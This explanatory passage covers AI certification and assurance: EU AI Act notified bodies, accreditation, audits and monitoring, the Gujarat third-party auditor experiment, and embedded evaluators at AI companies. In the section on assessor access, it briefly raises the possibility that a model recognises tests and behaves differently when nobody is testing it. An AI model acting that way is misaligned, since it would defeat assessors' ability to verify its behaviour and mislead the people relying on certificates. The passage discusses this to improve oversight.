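Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases under the AI Act. If an agent chooses among documented tools in ways the provider foresaw and assessed, this is not a substantial modification. If it updates its model from experience in ways the provider did not plan for, this may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that finds new ways to combine its tools, or whose memory gradually changes how it works. The test for software changes in EU product law was designed for separate updates, and here there is no single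 update to assess.

An agent can take on a new purpose by itself. CERRE describes general-purpose assistants that might contribute to high-risk tasks even though no company deployed them for that. The Act's rule on changed purposes applies to whoever changed the purpose, and in these cases there may be no one who did.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. For example, an assessor could run Monday's and Friday's snapshots on the same 200 applications. Because agents can answer differently each time, the assessor should also run Monday's snapshot twice to see how much the results vary when the agent hasn't changed.

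*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, which ties the certificate to an exact configuration. Any change to the model, prompts, tools or memory would then count as a substantial modification. This rule is clear, but an agent that saves something to memory every day could lose its certificate every day. It would be more practical to certify fixed limits on what the agent can do, such as which files it can open and how much it can spend, and to require a new assessment when someone changes those limits.

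### Expiry, audits, monitoring and suspension

Expiry dates are easy to enforce and work even if nobody notices a problem. Under *Article 44* of the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses such as biometrics. The provider can extend it only after a reassessment. deVadoss criticises the Act for having no expiry. These certificates do expire, but the criticism is right about systems that providers assess themselves, such as the sorting tool. Even four years is a long time in AI, since a provider that updates its system every month would release 48 updates before the certificate expired.

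Surveillance audits can catch problems earlier, but they take auditors' and staff time. If a fault appears at a random time and only an annual audit would reveal it, it will go undetected for six months on average. Auditors may also examine records without testing the current version of the system.

Testing more often shortens this delay but gives bad systems more chances to pass. deVadoss simulated histories of 24 certification rounds, with 400 trials in each round. About 30% of the systems had a failure rate of exactly 5%, the limit, and should not have passed. When the assessor used the same test every time, 94% of the good systems passed, but at least one bad system passed in 23% of the histories. Halving the permitted risk of error each round reduced the 23% to 1%, but then only 21% of the good systems passed.

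**Continuous monitoring** checks a system's work during use, but someone has to know the right answers. If recruiters need five minutes to judge an application, a weekly sample of 100 takes them more than eight hours. Small declines are also hard to detect. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, and the monitor always detected the rise, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 tasks in 45% of cases.

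Automatic suspension limits the damage after an alarm, but a person or another system must then do the work. In the simulation where the AI system's failure rate rose to 20%, this fallback failed 1% of the time. Switching to it prevented 19 failures per 100 tasks, so it was worthwhile only if the extra cost per task was less than 19% of the cost of a failure. A regulator that counts only the AI system's failures would overlook the fallback's extra cost and always favour suspension.

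Under Article 44, notified bodies must act proportionately, and they can restrict a certificate instead of suspending it. For example, if a triage system becomes unreliable only for older patients, nurses could assess those patients themselves while the hospital keeps using the system for everyone else.

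## Who is fit to certify, and who checks them?

An employer who can't judge the sorting tool usually can't judge the body that certified it either. Someone else has to check that the assessors know enough about AI and can afford to lose a customer they fail.

### Accreditation

A certification body that wants accreditation applies to a national accreditation body, which examines it against the standard for its kind of work. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. Laboratories and inspection bodies have their own standards.

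The difference matters for AI because a team that is good at auditing a company's procedures may never have tested a model. Neither the EU nor its member states have decided which standard applies to notified bodies, the assessors that member states designate under the AI Act. The association of European accreditation bodies has made a non-binding recommendation to use ISO/IEC 17065 for biometric systems, because the assessor has to examine the technical documentation as well as the company's quality management.

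ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what auditors need to know about the technology. Accreditation is generally voluntary, and an unaccredited company can sell certificates too, so a buyer should check whether the issuer of such a certificate is accredited to issue it.

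### Accreditation is not designation

In March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.

Accredited bodies such as DEKRA must also be designated before they can carry out the assessments and issue the certificates the Act requires. Accreditation shows that a body is competent, while designation is a separate decision by a member state's notifying authority, which then informs the Commission and the other member states. In its announcement, DEKRA describes itself as authorised to carry out assessments but does not mention a designation. It also urges manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, a deadline the EU has since moved to December 2027.

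The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of notified bodies, so a provider can check whether a body has been designated. A country needs a notifying authority before it can designate anyone, and many missed the August 2025 deadline to set one up. By 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted only nine member states that had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, and six that had named neither. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that such delays also affect the bodies that assess medical devices containing AI.

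### What each notified body may assess

The European Union's Digital Omnibus limits each notified body to the kinds of AI it is competent to assess. It introduces 22 codes, and a body's designation covers only the codes it applied for and received.

| Type of code | Number of codes | What they distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 11 | The product law that applies, such as those on toys, lifts or medical devices |
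| Biometric uses | 3 | Remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AI technologies | 8 | Rule-based systems; machine learning on structured data, sound, text or images; systems that learn from their environment; generative AI; emerging technologies, including agents |

A body would need the codes for emotion recognition and, presumably, images to assess the emotion recogniser from the film installation. If its only technology code was for sound, it could assess software that detects anger in voices, but not software that detects it in faces. There is no code for hiring, because providers of hiring tools assess themselves.

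The technology codes are rather broad. The code for images covers both retina scanners and face recognition, which fail in different ways. AI agents fall under the code for emerging technologies that have no code of their own, although an agent built on a language model could also fall under the code for generative AI. The Commission can add or split codes as it learns more.

Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can start assessing AI in those products sooner, under their existing designation. The authorities must first have checked that these bodies meet the AI Act's main requirements on independence and competent staff. The bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply.

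### Who pays the assessor?

In most certification schemes, the provider chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor that fails too many systems may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and restricts their consultancy work, but the provider still pays them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But auditors often charged less than it cost to take all the required measurements,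 so they probably skipped some of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant or the auditor.
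- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

In the plants that still hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter, which damages the lungs, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement reduced false passes by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, especially the worst polluters.

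The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The results also show that rotating auditors and threatening to decertify them, as Gujarat already did on paper, are not enough if nobody checks the readings.

A regulator could try the same approach with AI. It could collect a fee from all providers, assign each one a certification body at random, and have a second body retest a random sample of the certified systems. Suppose the second body retests ten systems that the first certified. If 29% of the first body's certificates are wrong and retests always catch the errors, the chance that all ten pass is 0.71¹⁰, about 3%. If only 6% are wrong, the chance is 54%. Ten retests would therefore expose a very lenient body but could easily miss one that makes occasional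 mistakes.

There are two obstacles to applying the Gujarat audit model to AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but two honest assessors can disagree about whether a gap between demographic groups is acceptable, so retesting works only if the metric and threshold are fixed in advance. The plants in Gujarat also had no choice about being audited. A company seeking a voluntary certificate could withdraw if it were assigned a strict assessor, so random assignment suits compulsory certification better.

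### What does an assessor need to see?

Even a competent and independent assessor can miss a problem if the provider gives them too little access. The sorting tool's provider could give an assessor several kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the provider set limits before testing and followed its own procedures | Whether the reported results are true |
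| Queries | How the tool handles applications the assessor has chosen | Whether employers get the same version, and whether it saw similar tests in training |
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Whether it is the version on sale, and which inputs are most likely to make it fail | What the provider knew about its faults |
| Training data | Whether the data resemble real applicants or contain the test cases | How the provider chose between several trained versions |
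| Staff and internal records | Whether earlier tests failed, and whether managers ignored warnings | Anything that nobody wrote down or is willing to talk about |

An assessor can check many claims about a system's behaviour just by querying it. To estimate the gap in how the tool treats women and men, the assessor needs suitable applications and the tool's decisions on them, but not its weights. Query results are much weaker evidence that a rare failure never happens, or that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. For those claims, an assessor may also want to search the model's internals for signs that it recognises tests, read its written reasoning, and examine records of real use.

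More access also creates more risk for the provider. A copied model or dataset could be valuable to a competitor, and rejected applicants did not agree to let an auditor read their CVs. The assessor can reduce both risks by working on the provider's own computers, but then it has to trust those computers or verify that the model on them is the one customers use.

### Assessors inside AI companies

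The companies that develop the most capable AI models have recently begun to give outsiders much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which unpublished information could go into the public report.

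In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

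Anthropic compares these evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners work for public authorities and have a legal right to see the books, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

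METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for details of how it trains models. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know what they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning.

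METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The scope matters as much as the redactions, because an assessor allowed to examine only one kind of risk cannot report on the others.

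### Why this is not yet certification

These assessors are third parties, and they see far more than most certification bodies do. But certifying something means confirming that it meets requirements, and there are no agreed requirements for them to apply. If METR finds that a company's research has doubled in speed, there is no standard for judging whether that is acceptable. Anthropic has an early warning threshold, but it set the threshold itself, and an outside team with extensive access could still conclude only that the models had plausibly crossed it. A certification body would need a threshold set by someone other than the company, and a way to measure whether a model exceeds it.

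There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. METR's reports and ordinary certificates both leave out most of the evidence behind them. Buyers can find out which standard a certificate's assessor applied and who accredited that assessor, but with METR's reports they depend on METR's reputation.

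AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI developers, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to rate how thorough an audit is. The levels, described in its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They would help readers compare audits, but a higher level means only that the auditor's findings are more reliable, and those findings could be that the company is dangerous.

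In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to a Reuters report from December, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check. The commitments are voluntary, and a standard for internal controls would support only something like a management system certificate.

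Arai and Jankovic, in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, summarise the report of a working group that wants joint certificates covering both a company's management system and its product. For a developer of large models, an embedded assessor could examine the management system and a separate laboratory could test the product. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let a second assessor check the first assessor's results.

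### Too few assessors, or too much competition?

METR's eleven-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Doing such a study every three months for each of the six American companies would take 660 weeks of work a year, enough for about 14 people, and would cover only one question about each company. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of two leading developers.

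Public authorities are short of people as well. The EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Private money could help. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. However, Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and a closer partnership makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they do. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology.

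More certification bodies would shorten waiting times and reduce prices. But when providers choose their own certifier, bodies may also compete by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Assessors can also profit from a reputation for strictness, since buyers give more weight to a certificate that bad products do not get. This works only if buyers find out which certified products were bad, and many AI failures go unnoticed. It would therefore be safer to set fixed fees for assessors of AI systems and let them compete on how often their verdicts are confirmed when someone else repeats the test.

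### Who corrects a certifier's mistakes?

Accreditation bodies check certification bodies at regular intervals and can suspend their accreditation. Accreditation bodies also review one another. Under the AI Act, a notifying authority that has reason to doubt a notified body must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. It must make the body withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can step in. None of this applies to METR or the other embedded assessors, because no authority has accredited or designated them.

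The Act also requires a way to appeal against a notified body's decisions. A provider has reason to appeal if the body wrongly refuses a certificate, but not if it wrongly grants one. The people harmed by a wrongly granted certificate may not know that it exists. A supervisor who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly that notified bodies are too strict, and may push them to be more lenient. In the PIP case, a government inspection uncovered the fraud that the notified body had missed.

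Incident reports could correct this bias if someone traced each serious failure back to the body that had certified the system, but few countries are ready to do this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluation, verification and accountability.

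Reports will miss failures that nobody notices, so supervisors also need to retest certified systems at random, as the agency in Gujarat did with pollution readings. They could then publish how many of each certification body's systems they had retested and how many had failed. An employer choosing between two certified hiring tools could at least compare how often systems certified by each body had failed retests.
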